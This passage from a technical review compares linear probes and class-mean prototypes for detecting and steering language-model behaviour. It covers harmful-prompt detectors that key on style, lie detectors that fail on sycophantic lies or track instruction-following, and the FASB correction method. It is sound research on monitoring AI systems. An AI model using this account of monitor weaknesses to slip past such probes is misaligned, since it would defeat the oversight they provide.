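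In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the prompts with the harm removed, and probes on the first, middle and last layers all transferred poorly.

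Class means from the same data would very probably share this fault. Each class came from its own dataset, so the difference between the means would include every difference in style between the datasets. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the prompts with the harm removed lay among the malicious ones, so they would probably be closer to the malicious prototype. This is not certain, because the plot shows only the two directions of greatest variation.

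These results are better evidence about the training sets than about what a probe can learn. No harmless training prompts had the style of the malicious ones, so training did not penalise a probe for detecting style instead of harm. When asked directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly, so they could recognise harm even if the probes did not detect it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used a simple diagnostic for this problem. They applied two probes for harmful prompts to a pair of harmless datasets, where a detector of harm should find little difference:

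| Probe | AUROC, harmful against harmless | AUROC, two harmless datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| Middle layer | 0.933 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe was better at telling the two harmless datasets apart than at detecting harm. The middle-layer probe detected harm, but its scores also depended considerably on the source of the text. Scores based on class means at the early layer might well depend on the source too, since the means would come from the same examples and activations. The diagnostic works for both linear probes and class means, and requires no harmful examples.

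Some probes capture more than surface patterns. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, such as a particular kind of reasoning. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for text-only classifiers. The comparison did not include class means, so it is unclear whether they would have captured the same information.

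Better training examples can also repair a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-tested earlier lie-detection probes in situations where telling the truth and following instructions conflict. Several performed much worse, and some fell below chance, which suggests they had partly been detecting compliance with instructions. A new probe trained on data that included such conflicts had an AUROC of 0.976. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth and falsehood had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all these kinds of truth and falsehood together did well on each.

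Class means also benefit from conflicting examples, but they need more of them than logistic regression does. If a fifth of the examples in each class are conflicts, compliance occurs in 80% of the truthful answers and 20% of the lies, so the mean difference still contains 60% of the compliance component. That component disappears only when half of the examples are conflicts. Logistic regression can reduce the compliance weight with a smaller share of conflicts because those examples have high losses.

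### Predicting transfer with Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Researchers often compare a probe with a second one trained on new data to understand why the first transfers to some datasets and not others. Ordinary cosine similarity between the two probes' weights is a poor guide, because weights in directions where the activations barely vary affect the cosine but hardly affect the scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions.

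Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. For weight vectors v and w, it is

(v·Σw) / √[(v·Σv)(w·Σw)]

where Σ is the covariance of the new data with both classes together. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Suppose the coordinates vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the weights are (1, 10) and (1, −10). The ordinary cosine is −0.98, as if the probes were near opposites. The Mahalanobis version is +0.98, because nearly all the variation in both scores comes from the first coordinate.

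In the study by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC on new datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended this comparison to three models and 24 datasets. R² was above 0.93 in every condition, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for ordinary cosine similarity.

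They also proved why the relationship is nearly linear. If the second probe separates the new data almost perfectly, its scores can stand in for the labels, so the similarity is roughly the correlation between the first probe's scores and the true labels. For balanced classes whose mean scores are d standard deviations apart, that correlation is d/√(4 + d²). If the scores are Gaussian, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), as before:

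| d | Similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off as d grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79 with difference-of-means probes. The proof requires the reference probe to be close to the best possible direction, and the mean difference often isn't. When it isn't, its scores vary too much within each class to replace the labels. The probe being tested doesn't have to meet this requirement, so a mean difference should still be assessable against a trained reference, although Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte do not report that test.

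The method is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Training the reference probe requires labelled examples of the new data, and a developer who has those can measure the AUROC directly.

### Controls for a new probe

Before relying on a probe, a developer can run several inexpensive checks:

- Match the topics, wording and length of the two classes as closely as possible, and include harmless examples with alarming vocabulary. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a strict version for moral judgements, which keeps the morally loaded verb the same in both halves of every pair, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising the verb.
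- Leave out whole data sources, not just random examples. *Latent Undertow* (2026) retrained probes with each of 29 datasets held out in turn. The best design had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones.
- Shuffle the training labels and refit. AUROC on held-out examples should be close to 0.5, as in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), where it was 0.48. A clearly higher value suggests an error in the evaluation procedure. This check cannot reveal surface patterns, because shuffling breaks their connection with the labels too.
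- Train a classifier on the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses short sequences of characters for this. Wang and colleagues found that simple word counts usually exceeded 95% accuracy on their original datasets, so the high accuracy of their probes there was weak evidence of anything deeper.
- Compute a nearest-mean baseline from the same activations, with the same token pooling and data splits. If it matches the probe, training has added little. If the probe is better only on familiar sources, it has probably fitted details of those sources, and the class means may be the safer choice.

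## Choosing a direction for detection and a direction for steering

Fitting a detector also produces a vector that could steer the model: the weights of a linear probe, or the mean difference between a pair of prototypes. Either can serve as a steering vector if its sign is chosen so that it points away from the deviation, and FASB uses one source for both detection and steering. But a vector that detects a behaviour very well may hardly change it when used for steering. In most experiments, the best steering vector is closer to the mean difference than the best detector is.

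### Comparisons of two vectors

The mean difference did better in the earliest comparisons. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, choosing the best strength for each vector separately. The share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random vector, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. However, the mean difference also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more, with a KL divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe's weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show which vector works better when both change those predictions by the same amount.

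Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used true and false statements about cities to compute two vectors, the mean difference and the weights of a logistic regression. They then added each vector to the activations for false translations of Spanish words. An effect of 1 means that the model became as confident in the false translations as it was in true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference had an effect of 0.77 and the logistic regression weights 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate at classifying the translations. On the 70B model, the effects were 0.58 and 0.55. The comparison was repeated with five training sets, steering from false to true and from true to false. The mean difference had the stronger effect in all ten comparisons on the smaller model and in seven of ten on the larger one.

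The vectors also differed in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. If the probe's weights make an angle θ with the mean difference, the scaled vector is only cos θ times as long as the mean difference. At 70 degrees, it is about a third as long, which may partly explain the weak effect of logistic regression.

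*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a different intervention, reflecting activations across the plane perpendicular to the probe's weights. The mean difference again changed the output most, although its effect was fairly small in the middle layers.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *AXBENCH*, testing 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models with 144 training examples per concept. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

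| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered better. Simple word counts had a detection AUROC of 0.914, so the detection task may have been too easy to separate good detectors from very good ones. Wu and colleagues also trained a single vector, ReFT-r1, for both detection and steering. It did both reasonably well, but training it requires optimising the vector through the language model, which takes more compute than averaging activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any of the vectors.

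There is also a mathematical argument for the mean difference, which Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give for matched pairs. Let dᵢ be the desired activation minus the undesired one in pair i, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. If steering adds v to every undesired activation, the average squared distance to the desired ones is

mean of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = mean of ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

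Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v is the mean difference. So no other constant vector brings the undesired activations closer to their desired partners on average. But the theorem is only about activations, so it does not guarantee the intended change in the text.

Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and accepting correction. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the target behaviour 75% of the time on average when steered with the mean difference and 57% when steered with a classifier's weights. On open-ended questions, the mean difference had a larger effect for four behaviours and the classifier's weights for the other three. For the behaviour they plotted, the two vectors pointed in similar directions but the classifier's was much shorter, and the largest multiplier they tried was 3.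 Differences in steering strength, as well as direction, may therefore explain some of the multiple-choice gap.

They also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already favoured the desired answer. For all seven behaviours, steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while steering with the classifier's weights raised it, by 1 to 12 points. The drop from mean-difference steering is another reason to steer only when a detector flags a deviation.

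### A range of vectors at equal side effects

All these experiments compare a few fixed vectors, often at different levels of disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole range of vectors and matched their side effects. The range comes from LDA with shrinkage:

w = C′⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), rescaled to length 1

μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, and C′ is the covariance after shrinkage by γ, as before. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of γ from 0.001 to 0.999, plus γ = 1, which gives the mean difference.

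They used every vector w in two ways. For detection, they scored the last token's activation x as w·x and measured AUROC on held-out examples. For steering, they added r·‖x‖·w to the activations from the last prompt token onwards.

To measure side effects, they took 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and compared the model's probabilities for the next token without steering (p) and with it (q). The KL divergence for one sentence is

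Σ p·ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. They averaged this over the sentences and compared all vectors at the strengths that gave the same average, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept. These are small disturbances. If only two tokens were possible, a shift from 50% each to 53% and 47% would give a divergence of 0.0018.

The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of TruthfulQA's correct answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model read the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words.

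The ranges in the table include every tested γ whose result was within one standard error of the best. The last column gives the steering effect at γ = 0.5 as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Best γ for detection | Best γ for steering | Steering effect at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.5–0.76 | 0.997 | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.99–0.997 | 25% |
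| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.24–0.5 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.97 | 76% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.76 | 0.97 | 79% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.5 | 0.91–0.97 | 100% |

In all six cases, the best vector for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best vector for detection was. For truthfulness, the best detection vector steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, while for sentiment it steered about as strongly (99% to 111%). A vector between the mean difference and the best detection vector steered sentiment better still. When Sadeghi and Becker chose γ on one half of the held-out reviews, the resulting vector steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference on the other half.

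Even a γ of 0.97 or 0.99 can give a different direction from the mean difference, because a few directions in activation space have very high variance. Suppose one direction has 1,000 times the average variance. At γ = 0.99, its shrunk variance is 0.01·1,000 + 0.99, or about 11 times the average, so it gets about a tenth of its weight in the mean difference.

Detection was much worse with the mean difference (γ = 1), where AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.89, than near γ = 0.5, where it was between 0.96 and 0.98. A detector with one prototype per class would have the same AUROC as the mean difference, because its squared-distance score ranks activations in the same order. On Gemma, that would be only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. The mean difference still steered Gemma effectively, so poor detection is not a reason to reject a steering vector.

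### Why the best detector steers less well

A detector has to ignore variation unrelated to the behaviour, and it often does this by giving weight to coordinates in which the classes do not differ. The worked example for LDA showed how unequal variances change the weights. Correlations between coordinates can change them even more.

Suppose a behaviour adds 2 to the first coordinate of an activation and nothing to the second, so the mean difference is (2, 0). Something unrelated, such as text length, raises or lowers both coordinates together. Suppose also that each class is Gaussian, with a variance of 4.25 in each coordinate and a covariance of 4. Scoring by the first coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.75, because the unrelated variation makes the classes overlap. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes most of this variation. LDA does nearly this, with weights proportional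 to (4.25, −4), and has an AUROC of 0.98.

The second coordinate gets a large weight only because it helps cancel noise. Steering along these weights with a push of length 2 moves the activation by (1.46, −1.37). The first coordinate moves less than it would with the mean difference, and the second moves a long way even though the behaviour does not affect it. That part of the push is wasted at best, and it may change something else about the output.

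Sadeghi and Becker take the general argument from research on brain imaging, which distinguishes a filter (the weights that extract a signal) from a pattern (how the signal appears in the measurements). Write d for the mean difference, f for the share of examples in one class, and Σ for the covariance of both classes together:

Σ = C + f(1 − f)·ddᵀ

The matrix ddᵀ contains the products of every pair of coordinates of d. LDA's weights are w = C⁻¹d, and multiplying them by Σ gives

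Σw = [1 + f(1 − f)·(d·C⁻¹d)]·d

The left side lists the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score. The part in square brackets is a number, so this list is proportional to the mean difference. The mean difference is therefore the pattern that corresponds to the filter, which is the probe's weights. In the example, with equal classes, Σw is (6.1, 0), so the second coordinate is uncorrelated with the score despite its large weight.

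This explains why the mean difference is a natural choice for steering, but not whether it is the best one. The pattern describes how two sets of examples differ, and they may differ in topic. In the earlier experiment with a skewed mix of topics, the topic component weakened steering. A small covariance adjustment reduces such components if they vary widely within the classes, which may be why vectors with γ around 0.97 sometimes steer better than the mean difference.

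Sadeghi and Becker tested the explanation with a simple prediction. If only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour, then a vector's effect relative to the mean difference should be

(r_w / r_d)·cos(w, d)

where r_w and r_d are the strengths at which the two vectors have the same side effects. At the discriminant end of the range, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the vectors could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The prediction located the best γ for steering correctly in all six cases, and its correlation with the measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00.

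The predictions were less accurate about the size of the effects. At γ = 0.5, the predicted effect on truthfulness was 38% in Llama and 33% in Gemma, but the measured effects were 21% and 64%. The measured effects on sentiment were higher than predicted in all three models. Other components of the vectors evidently affect the output too.

### Other layers, texts and probes

The main experiments used one layer per model. Sadeghi and Becker repeated them at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best vectors for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best vectors for detection, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was a very early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer towards truthfulness at all.

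The best layer can also differ between detection and steering, so a detector's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to how well steering will work there. In layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers, the best truthfulness detector had an AUROC of 0.937, but steering with the mean difference had an effect of only 0.011, compared with 0.455 in layer 10. The comparison is rough because the permitted side effects differed between layers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

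The results also depend on the texts used. In the main experiments, the sentiment detector received up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts included only the first 24. The truthfulness prompts for steering also contained an instruction that the detector's texts lacked. In a control experiment with matching texts for both roles, steering again worked better with vectors closer to the mean difference in all six cases. But the advantage of intermediate vectors for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The sentiment vectors at γ = 0.5 steered 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference, compared with 76–100% in the main experiments.

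Gemma's truthfulness results changed the opposite way. Without the instruction, the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and the vector at γ = 0.5 had a 30% stronger effect. So the mean difference does not always steer better, even when the best steering vector is closer to it than the best detector is.

Rotating activations towards each vector instead of adding it produced the same ranking of vectors in the four cases where the comparison was possible. With rotation, an intermediate vector steered truthfulness 73% more strongly than the mean difference in Llama and 40% more strongly in Qwen. These figures may overstate its advantage, because the method rotated activations more on the test questions than on the neutral sentences used to match side effects, mainly for the intermediate vectors.

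Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) also found, in *Pretty Linear Liars*, that good probes can be poor steering vectors. They trained linear regressions to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with that of someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's answer moved to the new decade. With an unregularised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. It fell to 7.1 with the best regularised probe and 6.4 with a vector optimised directly for this test. The optimised vector was 85 degrees from the unregularised probe but only 26 degrees from the regularised one.

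Their explanation is a formula for the probe's weight along each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the regularisation strength and n is the number of examples. As in LDA without shrinkage, a component with tiny variance can get a huge weight from sampling noise when λ is zero. For a two-class label, a very large λ leads back to the mean difference. In Llama, steering improved up to an intermediate λ and then got worse.

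The unregularised probe may have failed partly because the intervention was too small. Activations hardly varied along its direction (a variance of 0.02, against 3.8 for the regularised probe), so exchanging their values changed very little. But Emneby and colleagues also found that, in a second, much smaller model, the unregularised probe predicted held-out data more accurately than the regularised one and still had almost no effect on the output. Held-out accuracy therefore cannot replace a steering test.

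### Moving the vectors to another model

A developer who replaces the language model might want to keep the old vectors. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models, using neutral text without concept labels. Let M be the map from the old model to the new one and N the map in the opposite direction. A steering vector v is a change in the activation, so it becomes Mv. A probe with weights w has to score activations of the new model, which N first converts back:

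w·(Nx) = (Nᵀw)·x

The moved probe's weights are therefore Nᵀw. Using the steering formula instead can ruin the probe. For probes moved into Gemma, that formula left at most 17% of the AUROC above chance, relative to Gemma's own probe. With the correct formula, the probes kept 81% to 91% in all twelve tests. The mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller percentage than the corresponding probe kept in eleven of the twelve tests.

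That comparison overstates how well the probes transferred, because AUROC changes little near its maximum of 1 even when the separation between the classes changes a lot. When separation is measured as the distance between the classes in standard deviations, the probes transferred better in nine of the twelve cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. After a change of model, recomputing the mean difference from the original examples is probably safer than transferring it.

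### Using a probe to decide when to steer

Sadeghi and Becker also combined detection and steering, using a probe to choose when to steer the model and the mean difference to steer it. They wanted the model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. They took 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and sampled six answers per question from each model. Before the model began to answer, the probe predicted whether none of the six answers would be correct. They steered the model only if the probe's score exceeded the 90th percentile of scores for correctly answered questions.

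The table gives the increase in "I don't know" answers in percentage points. Uncertain errors are questions where the model gave a wrong main answer, repeated it in at most two of its five other answers, and got none of the six right.

| Model | Uncertain errors, all steered | Uncertain errors, probe decides | Correct answers, all steered | Correct answers, probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.4 | 28.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
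| Qwen | 30.1 | 25.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma | 18.3 | 17.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The success criterion, set before the experiment, required the probe to preserve at least 80% of the benefit on uncertain errors while causing at most half of the damage to correct answers. The probe met this criterion only in Qwen. In Llama, it preserved 65% of the benefit. In Gemma, there was little damage to prevent, and the probe reduced the number of lost correct answers only from five to four.

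This criterion may be too strict, since weaker steering of every question would also do less damage. When its strength was set to lose the same number of correct answers, steering every question converted 25% of uncertain errors in Llama, 12% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma. Steering with the probe did better in all three, and by a wide margin in Qwen. But a simpler rule, steering when the model's probabilities for the first answer token were widely spread, passed the original test in Llama and failed in the other two. This rule is a useful baseline because it needs no probe.

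Even without a probe to limit it, steering turned only 2% to 5% of confident errors into "I don't know". An error counted as confident if the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of the five other samples. Among errors where another sample had been correct, steering corrected only 3% to 11%, about as many as a random vector did. On uncertain errors, the probe's own weights steered 73% to 100% as strongly as the mean difference, so using separate vectors for detection and steering mattered less for this concept than for truthfulness.

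### Testing the two vectors separately

Choosing the detection vector and the steering vector separately is safest, even if both come from the same activations. For detection, a developer can compare trained probes, several values of γ and the class means on held-out examples, using AUROC or recall at the required false positive rate. Including data from new sources is useful because the large gap that Sadeghi and Becker measured within single datasets may shrink elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark found that in their two larger models, the mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression on unfamiliar datasets.

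For steering, the mean difference is a good starting point, and a few vectors with γ between about 0.9 and 0.997 are easy to add. The developer should adjust the strength of each vector until all of them have the same side effects on unrelated text, and include a random vector to see how much steering in an arbitrary direction achieves. The final comparison needs complete generated answers. Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in probabilities for truthfulness and sentiment, but a higher probability for the right answer may not change which answer the model writes. They also measured side effects only on the next token of neutral sentences, which could miss damage that builds up over a long reply.

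Their evidence comes from three concepts and three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. It covers single vectors computed with a closed formula, not probes trained by logistic regression, which can point in a different direction when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A trained probe may therefore steer better or worse than these results suggest. A developer who wants to steer with its weights can include them in the same test.

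## Correcting a generation after a deviation is detected

A system that corrects text while the model is writing needs a detector, a steering vector and a rule for where to start rewriting. FASB, by Cheng and colleagues, has all three and comes in two versions, one with linear probes and one with prototypes. These versions provide the most direct comparison of the two detectors in a complete system, but each also steers with its own vector, so a difference in results could come from the detector, the vector or both.

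### How FASB corrects an answer

After each token that LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the main test model, generates, FASB averages the deviation probabilities from the 24 attention heads whose classifiers were most accurate on held-out examples. If the average p exceeds a threshold β, FASB deletes the last 10 tokens and writes them again. From then on it adds r·v to the output of each selected head, where v is that head's steering vector and

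r = α·p

The developer chooses the scale α in advance.

Suppose α is 60, the threshold β is 0.5, and the average stays below 0.5 until token 24, where it reaches 0.55. FASB keeps the first 14 tokens, deletes tokens 15 to 24, and sets the steering strength r to 60 × 0.55 = 33. It then regenerates the text from token 15 onward with that strength. If the average had peaked at 0.49, FASB would not have steered, so the strength jumps from 0 to at least 30 at the threshold.

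In the published algorithm, FASB corrects an answer at most once. It doesn't update the steering strength afterwards or check the new text. The first check comes at token 10, so an answer that fails it is regenerated from the beginning.

These rules limit how much the adaptive strength varies in practice. When an answer passes the check at one token and fails at the next, p is usually only just above the threshold, and r only just above 30. Much larger values can arise mainly at the first check. Also, p measures the detector's confidence rather than the severity of the error. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model that names Paris as the capital of the United States needs a stronger correction than one that names New York, but a good detector could be equally sure that both answers are wrong.

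A developer might also want to check the rewritten text. The steered activations are poor evidence for this, because steering pushes them towards the normal side regardless of the text's content. Running the new text through the model again without steering is safer, and is much quicker than generating it.

### The probe version and the prototype version

The probe version trains a logistic regression for each head and uses its weights both to detect and to steer. The prototype version detects with a softmax over cosine similarities to the two class means and steers with the difference between those means.

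Cheng and colleagues tested both on TruthfulQA, where two finetuned language models judged whether each answer was truthful and informative. The combined score is the share of answers judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative. In TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form, MC1 is the share of questions where the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to all the true options together. The last row of the table is the average accuracy on six other multiple-choice tasks. All figures are percentages.

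| Measure | No steering | Probe version | Prototype version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 66.83 | 93.88 | 88.37 |
| Informative | 99.51 | 85.81 | 94.98 |
| Combined | 66.50 | 80.56 | 83.94 |
| MC1 | 33.41 | 48.71 | 46.14 |
| MC2 | 51.07 | 66.58 | 64.30 |
| Six-task average | 65.1 | 78.8 | 76.3 |

Both versions greatly improved on the unsteered model. The probe version gave more truthful answers and did better on multiple choice, while the prototype version gave more informative answers and had the higher combined score. On the six tasks, about nine tenths of the probe version's lead came from StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story (93.5 against the prototype version's 86.1), and from a test of logical inference (80.0 against 73.7). The two versions were within 0.6 points on three of the other four tasks.

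Cheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the two versions' answers were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points for the combined score and 2.5 points for MC1. The observed gaps are 3.4 and 2.6 points, so chance could explain either. The gaps in truthfulness and informativeness are several standard errors, so the trade-off between the two is more certain than the overall ranking.

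The results are even weaker evidence about the detectors themselves, because the two versions also differ in steering vector, selected heads and search ranges. On TruthfulQA, the probe version could use thresholds from 0.4 to 0.5 and strengths from 40 to 80, while the prototype version had a fixed threshold of 0.5 and strengths from 25 to 55. On the six tasks, the search covered 104 combinations of threshold and strength for the probe version and 41 for the prototype version, which gave the probe version more chances of a lucky result. Cheng and colleagues remark that the probe is typically the more accurate classifier, but they show accuracies only for the probe's heads.

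FASB's gains on multiple-choice tests may partly reflect how well its detector classifies the options, rather than how well steering corrects the model. The model does not write an answer in these tests, so there is no text to go back and correct. If FASB scores each option separately and steers only on those the detector flags, the detector can directly change the probability the model assigns to each option. This could explain why accuracy on StoryCloze rose from 60.2% to 93.5% with FASB, while no other steering method exceeded 63.5%.

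Most of the further tests used only the probe version. It raised MC1 from 50 to 69 on the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Probes and vectors from TruthfulQA also raised MC2 from 49.5 to 59.3 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 61.2 to 67.6 on TriviaQA. Whether the prototype version transfers equally well is unknown.

### Is the prototype version only a gentler push?

Stronger steering tends to make a model more truthful but less informative, because it avoids false claims by saying less. The prototype version might therefore be more informative only because it pushes less hard. The two scales are not comparable, since a probe's weights and a mean difference can have very different lengths. But Cheng and colleagues tested the probe version at many strengths, so it is possible to look for one with similar truthfulness:

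| Version and strength | Truthful | Informative | Combined | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 35 | 82.01 | 93.88 | 76.99 | 43.33 | 62.66 |
| Probe, 45 | 83.61 | 93.88 | 78.49 | 45.04 | 63.84 |
| Probe, 50 | 87.15 | 91.80 | 80.05 | 45.04 | 64.52 |
| Probe, 60 | 93.88 | 85.81 | 80.56 | 48.71 | 66.58 |
| Probe, 100 | 97.83 | 18.51 | 18.11 | 55.75 | 74.35 |
| Prototype | 88.37 | 94.98 | 83.94 | 46.14 | 64.30 |

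At a strength of 50, the probe version is about as truthful as the prototype version and loses its lead on multiple choice, with an MC1 of 45.0 against 46.1 and an MC2 of 64.5 against 64.3. Its better multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA may therefore come entirely from stronger steering. At a strength of 100, MC1 and MC2 are high although fewer than one in five written answers is informative, so these measures are a poor guide to written answers.

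A gentler push accounts for roughly half of the difference in informativeness. Interpolating between strengths of 50 and 60 gives the probe version an informativeness of about 90.7% at the prototype version's level of truthfulness, which narrows the gap from 9.2 points to 4.3.

The remaining 4.3 points could come from the detector, the selected heads, or the mean difference being a better steering vector, as it was for truthfulness in most of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The threshold is a less likely cause, because raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 changed the probe version's informativeness by less than half a point. Cheng and colleagues report only one strength for the prototype version, so we can't tell whether it keeps its advantage at other levels of truthfulness.

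### How far to go back, and when to check

The next table shows variants of the probe version. The first row is the full method, and each other row changes one or two parts of it.

| Variant | Combined | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, back 10 tokens | 80.56 | 48.71 | 66.58 |
| No backtracking | 62.11 | 35.01 | 53.55 |
| Decision from the question alone | 72.55 | 41.86 | 59.88 |
| Back to the beginning | 81.60 | 48.83 | 67.62 |
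| Check the complete answer, back to the beginning | 81.96 | 50.67 | 67.48 |
| Same strength for all flagged answers | 82.08 | 42.96 | 62.06 |

Without backtracking, FASB keeps the text already generated and steers only what follows, and the combined score drops by 18 points, the largest change in the table. This makes sense for short factual answers, where the first few words often contain the false claim and the rest elaborates on it. In trials that backtracked 2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens, going back further generally gave better results.

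*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) also found early intervention more effective, on the different task of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards step-by-step reasoning on grade-school maths problems. Steering worked best when it began at the first token of the answer and weakened with delay, possibly because the model had by then effectively committed to an answer.

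The timing of the check also matters. One variant checks for deviation using only the question and another uses the complete answer, but both steer the answer from its beginning. Checking the complete answer gave a combined score 9 points higher. This check uses what the model actually wrote, and the detector's input activation resembles its training data. However, the model has to write every flagged answer twice. Going back 10 tokens instead requires generating only 10 extra tokens, and the combined score was 1.4 points lower than when checking the complete answer.

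Using the same strength for all flagged answers gave the highest combined score in the table, 82.08, although MC1 and MC2 fell. Cheng and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence for adaptive strength, but it supports adaptive strength only for multiple choice. For written answers, a fixed strength did at least as well and is simpler to tune.

### An inconsistency in the baseline

Cheng and colleagues report that FASB without backtracking scored below the unsteered model (62.11 against 66.50), and conclude that steering after a deviation comes too late. Other results in the paper cast doubt on the unsteered baseline. At a strength of 2, where steering should hardly matter, 84.35% of answers were informative, compared with 99.51% for the unsteered model. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to weak steering, but the share was the same at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, where FASB should steer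 few answers or none.

More likely, the baseline run differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the maximum answer length. The nearly unsteered runs had combined scores between 54.9 and 56.7. Compared with these, steering without backtracking helped a little, and the full method gained about 24 points instead of 14. Backtracking still made a large difference, but whether late steering is worse than none depends on which baseline is right.

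### Does it help to steer only some answers?

FASB is meant to leave good answers unchanged. To show that this helps, Cheng and colleagues compare it with inference-time intervention, which steers every answer and had a combined score of 76.11. FASB with a threshold of zero is a fairer comparison because it flags every answer at token 10 and rewrites it from the beginning, but keeps everything else the same. The table shows results for the probe version with this setting and several others. The last three columns count flagged answers by where the detector flagged them.

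| Threshold | Truthful | Informative | Combined | Tokens 0–10 | Tokens 10–20 | Tokens 20–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 90.45 | 86.42 | 78.16 | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 80.68 | 91.69 | 73.98 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | 90.45 | 86.42 | 78.17 | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 93.88 | 85.81 | 80.56 | 304 | 94 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 90.94 | 86.17 | 78.37 | 166 | 159 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 75.15 | 84.21 | 63.29 | 21 | 109 | 222 |
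| 0.9 | 65.04 | 84.35 | 54.86 | – | – | – |

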